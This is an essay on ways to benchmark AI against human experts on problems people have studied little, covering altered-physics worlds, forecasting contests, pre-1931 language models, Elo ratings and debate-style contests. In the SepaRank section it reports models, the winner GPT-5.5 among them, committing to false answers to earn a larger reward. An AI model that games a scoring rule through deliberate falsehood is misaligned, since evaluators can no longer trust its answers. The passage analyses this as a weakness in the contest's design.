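Cost affects the comparison too. Astra's run with the Provider Adapter cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human tests cost roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. For the price of one AI attempt at a game, the foundation could have paid more than 20 people to try it and counted only the best result. Astra might still have won, but probably by a smaller margin.

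Other collections of games have similar limits. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 106 people each played ten games from a benchmark called AI GameStore for two minutes per game, and that the median human score is set to 100. An AI that scores 150 on this scale is better than a typical beginner, but a skilled player might score 150 too.

### Worlds with different physics

Simulated physics makes it easier to measure how good an answer is, because the designers know exactly which laws they wrote into the simulation. In NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues (2026), an AI has to discover laws that the designers have altered. For example, the force of gravity might fall with the cube of distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

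NewtonBench also varies complexity in a controlled way. It covers 12 areas of physics, with 27 versions of the task in each, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). The versions combine three levels of equation difficulty, three altered laws, and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system. Researchers can therefore keep the law the same and see the effect of hiding it among more equations.

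The AI gets two scores, neither of which depends on how well people do. The first is whether its formula is equivalent to the true law, ignoring the values of physical constants. The second is how far its predictions are from the truth on 5,000 new inputs. The best possible error is zero, and the size of the error still separates a good approximation from a poor one.

But changing an exponent does not make a problem unstudied, since physicists have known how to find exponents for centuries. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier tests for mostly using known laws with different parameters and telling the AI which variables matter. Its own test uses simulated worlds with more unusual force laws. The AI places particles in a world, takes noisy measurements of their movements and revises its theory. Its score depends partly on how well the theory predicts the paths of particles the AI has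 not seen.

Some tests pair ordinary physics with altered physics, which is close to what a test of the attention claim requires. *SciGame* (2026) presents real scientific relations and altered versions of them in the same format. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has one scene with normal physics and 14 others that each change a single law. The attention claim predicts that AI systems would have a larger lead over physicists on the altered laws than on the normal ones, as with the variant of Erdős's first problem.

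The result would be hard to interpret, though. On the real law, both sides may remember the answer and score close to 100%, so neither could show a clear lead. On the altered law, habit can cause mistakes, as it did when models had to use redefined arithmetic. The side that is slower to give up its old beliefs will do worse, even if it is no worse at studying something new.

SciGame is also small, with 44 families of tasks, mostly from physics. Its experiments repeat each condition only three times and cover few models, most of them from OpenAI's GPT family. An invented game unlike anything familiar would avoid the problem of false beliefs and let researchers decide how much people get to study it.

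### An experiment that varies human study

In the historical record, the problems that people neglected differ from those they studied in difficulty, importance and much else. An experimenter can remove these differences by measuring the lead in an invented world, having people study that same world, and then measuring the lead again. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Write a program that generates worlds with 3, 6 or 12 interacting rules and calculates the best possible score in each.
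2. Give every world to skilled newcomers and to an AI, without any notes, and score both.
3. Pay a team of researchers to study each world for 100 hours and write down what they learn.
4. Give those notes to a different group of newcomers and a fresh copy of the AI, and score both again.

Both sides would have a stated budget and the same time limit, including time for reading the notes. The human groups should be equally skilled before and after the study, and prizes should give them a reason to try hard. The scale should run from 0% for random play to 100% for the best possible score, with no cap below that.

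Suppose the AI scores 60% and the humans 40% before the study, and the AI scores 75% and the humans 70% afterwards. The AI's lead falls from 20 points to 5, as the attention claim predicts. The lead also falls as a share of the headroom (the points the humans missed), from a third (20 of 60) to a sixth (5 of 30). In the toy model that share did not change with study, so a result like this would support the claim even for people who prefer to measure the lead as a share.

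Other results would count against it:

| AI before and after study | Humans before and after study | Lead before and after | Attention claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 40% and 70% | 20 and 5 points | Supported |
| 60% and 80% | 40% and 60% | 20 and 20 points | Not supported |
| 60% and 90% | 40% and 60% | 20 and 30 points | Contradicted |
| 30% and 70% | 40% and 70% | −10 and 0 points | Contradicted |

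The result in the third row could occur if the AI made much better use of the notes. A person may have time to read only a few pages, while an AI can read all of them and combine ideas from different parts. We would expect the result in the fourth row if the AI depends heavily on human work. The experiment would therefore test the toy model's two assumptions, that both sides benefit equally from inherited knowledge and that the AI is just as capable without it.

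An experiment of moderate size could be enough. If the change in the lead varies from world to world with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 35 worlds of equal complexity would give an over 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 15 points at the usual 5% significance level. Studying each world for 100 hours would take 3,500 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person. Testing three levels of complexity would triple that. This is much less work than a comparison based on rare successes would take, because every attempt produces a graded score.

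The researchers' notes should include the ideas that failed, because knowing them can save the next person a lot of time. A polished solution leaves them out. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), participants played three games whose goals they did not know, and said everything they were thinking into a microphone. The researchers could do the same as they work, and the transcripts could supplement their written notes. Testers should also check that the AI can read any diagrams. Otherwise, the AI's lead might shrink just because only the people could use them.

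A hundred hours is very little compared with the centuries that people have spent on chess. Measuring the AI's lead after 1, 10 and 100 hours would show whether it was still falling at the end or had levelled off. The experimenters could also vary the quality of feedback, telling the researchers the result of each move in some worlds and only an occasional total in others. If expertise depends on feedback, as the research that Sotala reviews suggests, study should reduce the AI's lead much less in the worlds with only occasional totals.

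This kind of experiment could refute the attention claim for a given AI and a given class of worlds. Before starting, the researchers would choose the smallest fall in the lead they would consider important, such as 5 points. The claim would fail if the lead grew with study, or if the results were precise enough to rule out a fall of 5 points or more. A small experiment that found no significant change would not refute the claim, because the true fall might still be large.

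Testing the complexity claim requires a separate comparison of worlds with different numbers of rules but the same hours of study. The claim would fail if the lead stayed level or shrank as the number of rules increased. But if a world is so complex that both sides score close to zero, a small lead might only mean that they had too little time. The researchers would have to give both sides longer in those worlds before counting the result against the claim.

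## Can future or withheld facts serve as the answer key?

The designers of an invented world know the right answers because they wrote the rules, but tests about the real world can use facts that nobody knows yet. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. People and AI systems submitted forecasts, which Metaculus scored once the figure was known. No expert wrote the answer key, so it could not contain experts' mistakes, and no model could have memorised it.

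Testers can also use facts that some people know but the solver doesn't, such as the result of an unpublished experiment or a discovery made after a model's training data ends.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain can't be marked simply right or wrong, so testers need a scoring rule for probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

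| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Penalty | Bold forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Happens | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Second | Doesn't happen | 30% | 0.0900 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Third | Happens | 60% | 0.1600 | 20% | 0.6400 |
| Average | | | 0.113 | | 0.215 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events but has the worse score, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. If the third event had not happened, the average scores would have been 0.180 for the cautious forecaster and 0.015 for the bold one. Three events are too few to tell which forecaster is better.

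To see why the rule is proper, suppose an event has a true chance *q* of happening and the forecaster says *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast gets the lowest expected penalty. A rule that penalised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. With a true chance of 70%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

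The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the irreducible error. Nobody knows *q* for a real election, so a score of 0.1 could be excellent on hard questions and terrible on easy ones. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the Sun will rise. Forecasting tests therefore mostly show how forecasters rank, and much less about how much they could still improve.

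### Bots against human forecasters

AI forecasting systems, or bots, usually combine one or more language models with software that searches the news and organises the research. The table summarises results from Metaculus, Astral Codex Ten, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

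| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals against top bots, second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) | Professionals ahead by 20.0 points (95% interval 11.4 to 28.6) |
| The same contest, January to April 2026 (99 questions) | Professionals ahead by 1.3 points (95% interval −2.4 to 4.9) |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 (about 50 questions) | People first and second, a bot third |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Bots first, second and fifth, people third and fourth |
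| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters |

The first two rows compare the combined forecasts of a team of professionals and a team of bots. In 2026 the teams were almost level, but nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than every individual bot. The bots did relatively well on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although these samples were small.

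In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models given a standard prompt would pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. In July, Alexander estimated that the best specialised bots scored about 31 on the Metaculus scale, against 36 for the professionals. Because AI scores were rising by 0.9 points a month, he expected the bots to catch up in about six months.

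A bot won the Cup much sooner, on 5 September. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup. Jeffrey Liang says he built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat bots from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### How much fifty questions can show

A single Cup is weak evidence about who is more skilled. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the ten best bots in a 297-question tournament had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so fifty similar questions would give intervals about 21 points wide, more than three times the gap between the highest and lowest of those scores.

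With this much noise, a forecaster who is truly 5 points better than another would finish ahead about 75% of the time after 50 questions and 95% after 297, assuming their luck is independent. The Cup uses a different scoring system, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Bots taking the top two places is not decisive evidence of greater skill either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places partway through the summer Cup. If those ten contenders had been equally skilled, bots would have had a 22% chance of finishing first and second. One of Preseen's bots fell from the top ten in spring to around 40th midway through the summer.

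The human field was also weaker than its size suggests. In the spring Cup, a Metaculus bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but only 54 forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Cup rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for a long time, which suits a bot that can update every forecast whenever the news changes. People may have had little reason to update as often, since they shared a prize of only $5,000.

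The contest between teams gives more precise results because both sides answer the same questions and combining forecasts removes some of the noise. But it would still need roughly 1,300 questions to narrow its margin of error from about 3.6 points to 1.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many more questions. Some are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Others are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

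In July 2026, the top AI system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 15%. These results make a large human lead unlikely, but they do not establish that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

The human scores are also out of date. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty when comparing scores on different questions. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment has an interest in this dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are fair. One respondent in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually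 pass the human mark by chance. But the human mark is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

A more basic problem is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price. None of them, including Cassi and the superforecaster median, beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An AI can therefore score well by copying the market price, which pools other people's knowledge.

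*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reached a similar conclusion about AI models over 25 rounds of questions. It found that superforecasters added far more information than the models did, but it had only one round of human forecasts.

ForecastBench does not clearly support the claim that AI gains most on problems humans have not studied, because its two types of question differ in more than human attention. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions, but only two did on market questions. Traders had already worked on the market questions, whereas most of the dataset questions had not been studied individually. But dataset questions also involve looking up figures and calculating averages, which AI does well. A better test would use questions of one type, compare those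 that attract many traders with those that attract few, and hide the prices from everyone.

### Are trained people close to the limit?

The parity seen so far is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. A lasting AI lead over teams of professionals with their own simple tools would refute it. Alexander thinks the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive after two.

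A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody can predict these events any better, or only that AI systems read the same news as people and copy the same prices.

Combining forecasts can help separate these explanations. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%, a combined forecast of 70% has a Brier penalty 0.01 lower than the average of their two penalties, whatever happens. So if two forecasters have equal scores but disagree, the average of their forecasts will beat both, which means neither was at the limit. In the 2026 team contest, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The teams evidently disagreed often enough for a combined forecast to be worth testing. A small improvement would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they claim only that people are near the limit.

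### Predicting experiments before publication

Agreement does not prove that forecasters have reached the limit, because they may share the same mistake. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page and measures which does better. Fifteen experts predicted the winners of 50 tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote picked 24 of the 50 winners.

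Yet the fifteen experts' answers overlapped so much that they amounted to fewer than two independent opinions. A benchmark that used their consensus as its answer key would have been worthless. An AI model scored 0.31 on the half of the tests it was most confident about, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts had to answer every test, so comparing their scores with the model's favours the model.

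Results in the natural sciences are closer to research problems. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction tasks drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each task is to predict the outcome of an experiment from its description, and the answer is a choice between options, a number or a short explanation. Building the benchmark took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000.

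The 15 AI models predicted 14% to 26% of the tasks correctly, and a separate group of human experts predicted about 20%. Some models did slightly better than the average expert, though not necessarily better than the best. But the experts were much better at judging which outcomes could be predicted. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. The experts would therefore probably have been more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip.

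Sehwag and colleagues also tested the value of earlier work by giving the models relevant background collected by experts. This raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, and background that the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Human experts also answered with and without background, so comparing the AI's lead over them in the two conditions could test part of the attention claim.

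Published results can leak into training data, so the safest experiments to use are those that nobody has reported. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used 35 unpublished ideas for improving language models. Testing each idea took researchers 103 hours on average. The AI system then predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and was right on 21 (63.6%) of the 33 cases that did not end in a tie. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

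By contrast, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the model may have already read those papers or discussions of them. *InquiTree* (2026) addressed this problem by testing AI research agents on papers from before and after the agents' training cutoffs. The agents did worse on the later papers, but the study used only 30 papers, and the later ones may have been harder.

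### Models trained only on old text

Another way to withhold an answer is to train a model only on text written before people discovered it. Demis Hassabis has proposed ending the training text at 1911 and asking the model to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving such a system only the observations and constraints known at the time. If AI could rediscover old theories this way but not find new ones, the obstacle might lie in physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complex or impossible to test.

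As far as its makers know, talkie is the largest language model trained only on old text. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they report simpler tests.

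In one of these, models trained on pre-1931 text were given a few example programs in Python, a language that did not exist until decades later, and then tried to write new ones. They solved far fewer problems than otherwise identical models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests it had some ability to reverse an operation.

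Models trained only on old text are weak partly because such text is scarce and hard for machines to transcribe. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues think they could collect enough text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about what current AI could do with the same information.

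Later facts also leak into training easily. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a file may have the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could name the laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the current one contains information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, which may have passed on modern habits. A related project, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, rebuilt its model from a cleaner base because the standard version had been trained on some text from after 1900.

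Researchers check for leaks by measuring how much a description of each event surprises the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and found that surprise began to rise around the cutoff, as it should. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which trained a model on classical Chinese texts, describes the change as "a ramp, not a step". Surprise began to rise before 1840 because the court chronicles in the training data stopped at 1820, and officials did not compile the next set until 1856. A model's knowledge can end well before its official cutoff, even if a few later facts leak in. Models without that cutoff also showed a rise, so the curve alone cannot prove that nothing leaked.

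More recent cutoffs would allow stronger models. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 on scientific papers, patents and web text. It also rebuilt each model's vocabulary from that year's text, because a vocabulary made later could reveal which new words would become common. These models fill in missing words rather than write theories, but the same approach could work for larger models.

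Historical models could also test more directly than most designs whether AI gains most on problems people have studied least, because researchers can count the papers that existed on a subject by the cutoff date. They could compare discoveries that many laboratories were pursuing with discoveries that almost nobody was pursuing, such as the use of CRISPR to edit genes. They would have to compare the model with the time people actually took to make each discovery, because experts recruited now would already know the answers.

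Testers who know the answers can also leak them in subtler ways. Someone who asks a model trained only on text up to 1911 whether gravity might be the curvature of space has supplied the main idea. Testers might also recognise relativity among a thousand proposals, even though the model could not tell which one was right. To prevent this, they could fix the question and the number of proposals in advance, have the model rank its proposals, and penalise wrong ones.

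### Predicting an outcome is not solving a problem

Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's estimate was 7%, Preseen's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's answer cost $8 and took five minutes. All three forecasters may be well calibrated, but their estimates have not brought a cure for the common cold any closer.

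A forecaster can often do well by finding out how frequently similar projects have succeeded, without understanding the problem itself. An AI with a large lead in forecasting might therefore have no lead in finding a cure. AI can also solve a problem that good forecasters thought it probably wouldn't. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Anthropic released the Riemann proof that November. Past success rates were a poor guide to something new, and the forecasters could not know what the mathematicians and their AI systems would find.

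The cold question also could not be marked until 2040, when both forecasters will be long out of date. Some questions resolve within months, but people usually choose ones about events that journalists and analysts already follow. Toby Shevlane of the start-up Mantic says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some AI systems can now write their own forecasting questions. This might widen the range of questions, but somebody would still have to record the outcomes.

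The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid the wait for real events by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Testers can save a game and replay it many times, with and without a change to one decision, to see how often each outcome occurs and what effect the decision has. They can mark a forecast against the true probability rather than a single result, and work out how much of the error is unavoidable. To test problem-solving as well, they could ask the same AI to choose the decision that gives a losing civilisation its best chance, then replay the game to see how often that civilisation wins.

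## Can AI systems be ranked when no human can judge their answers?

Testers can rank AI systems even when they have no answer key, no program to check answers and no later event that would settle them. They can have the systems play against each other, set each other problems or look for mistakes in each other's work. They can also check whether a system's answers contradict one another, or compare how different systems reached the same correct answer. But most of these methods only rank AI systems against each other. To find out whether an AI's lead over people is larger on unstudied problems, testers would also have to include people and control how much anyone had studied the problems beforehand.

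### Contests and Elo ratings

Nobody has to know the best move in a contest, because the rules decide who wins. The Elo system, which chess uses, turns the results into ratings. A player who is 200 points ahead should score an average of 0.76 points per game. After each game, a player's rating changes by

*K* × (actual score − expected score)

where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and *K* sets how quickly ratings move. Suppose *K* is 20, and system A, with a rating of 1,600, plays system B, with a rating of 1,400.

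| Result | Change in A's rating | New ratings of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 20 × (1 − 0.76) = +4.8 | 1,604.8 and 1,395.2 |
| Draw | 20 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −5.2 | 1,594.8 and 1,405.2 |
| B wins | 20 × (0 − 0.76) = −15.2 | 1,584.8 and 1,415.2 |

Over many games, the ratings settle where expected scores match actual ones. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. A league of AI systems can therefore show that one system is rated 200 points above another, but not whether either is better than a person.

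Measuring that distance requires people to play too, though not necessarily against the best system. If the best human expert scores 24% against B, she is about 200 points below B and so about 400 below A. Comparing her with A through a weaker system can be more informative than a direct match, because it is hard to estimate the size of a gap from one-sided results. If a player loses all 50 games to a much stronger opponent, the rule of three shows only that the gap is probably at least 480 points.

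But this indirect comparison assumes that skill is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes the idea that all intelligent beings fall roughly on one line, and expects even the most capable AI to fail some seemingly obvious tasks. The assumption can also fail within a single game. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that Go programs that play far better than people have lost to simple strategies designed to beat them. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit the results. So it is safer to have the human experts play the top systems as well.

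Elo ratings that include people could provide the scores for an experiment that varies how long people study an invented game. If the attention claim is right, the rating gap between the AI systems and people should shrink after people have studied the game.

Comparing the gap in a new game with the gap in chess would be much less reliable, because the size of a gap depends on the format. If an AI wins 60% of single games against a person, with no draws, it leads by 70 points. In best-of-five matches, the same AI would win 68% of the time and lead by 133 points, although neither player has improved. A dice game would show a smaller gap than a game of pure skill, because luck affects who wins.

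Intelligence tests for people are also relative. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that an adult's IQ score is a position within the adult population, and that the difficulty of each question depends on who took the test. Romero, in *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, proposes a scale for AI whose levels depend on what share of the world's population would succeed. This would make the comparison with people explicit, but it would work badly for the hardest problems, because human success rates cannot show which of two problems is harder if nobody can solve either.

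### Problems that AI systems set each other

Most problems outside games have no rules that decide a winner. AI systems can still compete by writing problems for each other, so the test can become harder as the systems improve. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models wrote mathematics problems and tried to solve one another's. About 39% of the valid problems were useless for ranking because every other model solved them. But 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier models, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the rest.

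Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, although other models solved 62.9% of them on average. Writing hard problems is a different skill from solving them, so a combined score may not show which of the two a model is good at.

Rewarding a model whenever its opponent fails also encourages tricks. The model could ask what number it is thinking of, which nobody else can know. It could also ask for the factors of a product of two very large primes, the same trick an AI could use when writing an exam for people.

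Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to remove the incentive for such tricks with a contest called SepaRank. It rewards a model for writing questions that divide a group of other models. Each question goes through four steps:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer.
2. Other models, the solvers, see the question but not the committed answer. Each reports the probability that the committed answer is "yes".
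3. The proposer earns four times the variance of those probabilities. The reward is 0 if all the solvers give the same probability and 1 if half say 0% and half say 100%.
4. Each solver receives a Brier penalty based on how far its probability was from the committed answer.

Every model proposes once per round. Its score for the round is the average of its results as proposer and solver, after rescaling so that the two are comparable. With five solvers, the proposer's reward might look like this:

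| Question | Solvers' probabilities of "yes" | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| One that every model can answer | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 |
| Whether the proposer is thinking of an even number | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| One that divides the solvers | 90%, 90%, 90%, 20%, 10% | 0.54 |

If the committed answer to the last question is "yes", the first three solvers each receive a penalty of 0.01, and the others receive penalties of 0.64 and 0.81. The trick in the second row gains nothing as long as the solvers report that they are uncertain.

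Han and colleagues tried SepaRank on 11 models in two formats, with 10 games of 20 rounds in each. Proposers wrote short Python programs that returned 0 or 1 in one format, and questions in ordinary language in the other. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both, and GPT-4o mini came last. To save money, the models used little or no reasoning, so they might rank differently with full reasoning. The ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on existing benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order.

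A serious weakness is that the solvers' task is to predict the committed answer, which may be false. In the programming format, 13% of committed answers did not match what the program returned. These false commitments earned proposers 2.4 times the reward of true ones, possibly because some solvers answered with what the code appeared to return while others predicted a false commitment. One model's question was whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and its committed answer was "no". According to an online summary of the paper, *measuring intelligence beyond human*, the winner, GPT-5.5, committed to a false answer 41% of the time.

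Conversely, a model can lose points for being helpful. Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best solver in the programming format but came fifth overall. It put comments in 92% of its programs, often explaining what the code did, so the solvers tended to agree. The models also copied successful questions. In the ordinary-language format, duplicates rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

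In the programming format, testers could remove the reward for bluffing by running each program and scoring the solvers against its real output. They cannot do this for questions that nobody can check, the kind SepaRank is supposed to make usable.

SepaRank also discourages the questions that matter most to the attention claim. If a model asks about an unstudied problem that only it can solve, all five solvers should report 50%, and its reward will be zero. If one solver can also solve it and reports 100%, the reward is still only 0.16. A model far ahead of its rivals therefore has to ask easier questions to score well. Adding people as solvers would show where people rank, but the models' questions would still tend to leave out the problems on which the best AI has its largest lead.

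The Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* discusses the exam that 12 Grams of Carbon describes, in which an AI writes questions for human experts. The institute hopes to use such exams to establish that AI is ahead of people and to rank AI systems. This keeps people in the comparison, but testers would still need to control the choice of subject.

### People as referees of single mistakes

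An expert who cannot check a 50-page proof may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this fact to design a contest between AI models in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. They count an answer as correct unless a rival model finds an error in it that holds up when checked.

One model writes a question and its own answer. A second model can object that the question is unclear or the answer wrong, and the testers drop the question if the objection succeeds. Otherwise, the second model gives its own answer, and the first either accepts it or points to a specific error. The two can then debate the alleged error for up to five turns each. The other models vote on the objection, and a person decides only if the voters disagree.

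This procedure removes questions that the author cannot answer, but it does not remove every trick question. A request to factor the product of two enormous primes could still pass, because the author can give the correct factors.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, and the other seven tried to answer it. Of the 2,464 possible attempts, 1,897 counted towards the ranking, and the answering model won 65% of those. The ranking correlated with results on three mathematics competitions, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.85. Ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92% of outcomes on the rest, whereas always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 65% of the time.

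In the main experiment, people had to settle only 61 claims, in disputes about 44 answers, or about 2% of the outcomes. When Marro and colleagues replaced these people with AI models, including GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the contest, the ranking barely changed (correlations of 0.98 to 1). This is only limited evidence that a referee can be much weaker than the systems in the contest. If the AI models took over just those decisions, they could not have changed the ranking much even by deciding badly.

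The quality of the critics matters more. A wrong answer counts as correct if the rival model misses the error, so the strongest model may get credit for mistakes that only a still stronger model could find. The voting models may also share a false belief and unanimously uphold a bad objection, so that no person sees the dispute. Both failures seem more likely on unstudied problems, where neither the critics nor the referees can look up similar work.

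This design could still measure a lead over people. Marro and colleagues calculate the chance of a correct answer from the answering model's strength minus the question's difficulty, much as Elo uses the difference between two players' ratings. If human experts answered the same questions under the same rules, they would receive ratings on the same scale. Testers could then assign matched pairs of studied and neglected topics and compare the gaps between AI and human ratings. In the trial, the models wrote questions about established branches of mathematics and no people answered them, so it only ranked the models.

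### Answers that contradict each other

People can sometimes see that two answers cannot both be right without knowing which one is wrong. If an AI gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament, it must give the same team at least a 50% chance of reaching the final. Fluri and colleagues used such checks to test AI systems on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

The chess experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, the self-taught engine that also handled strange positions much better than GPT-5. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The score should stay the same if testers mirror the position and swap the players' colours. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score either. Playing a forced move should leave the score unchanged, and playing the engine's own recommended move should change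 it very little.

| Check | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 0.05% |
| Mirroring the position and swapping colours | 400,000 | 0.01% |

Some of these rare failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended, which let White force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for positions that cause contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

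The forecasting tests used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken. Fluri and colleagues asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but GPT-4 was off by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of pairs and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52.6%. GPT-4 failed a more complicated check, based on Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities, 58.8% of the time.

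A contradiction also shows that some of the error was avoidable, even before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event and a 60% chance to its opposite. The average Brier penalty for the two forecasts will be 0.26 whatever happens, but it would be 0.25 if the forecaster reduced both to 50%. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + *e*, changing both by the same amount so that they add up to 1 reduces the average penalty by *e*²/4.

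But consistent answers can be useless. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the checks on opposites and on Bayes' rule, and an engine that scores every position as a draw passes every chess check in the table. Models may also learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent overall. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

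Consistency checks work on unstudied problems because testers need to know only how the answers should be related. But they can't show that an AI is ahead of people, because an AI that contradicts itself less often than people do may still be further from the truth.

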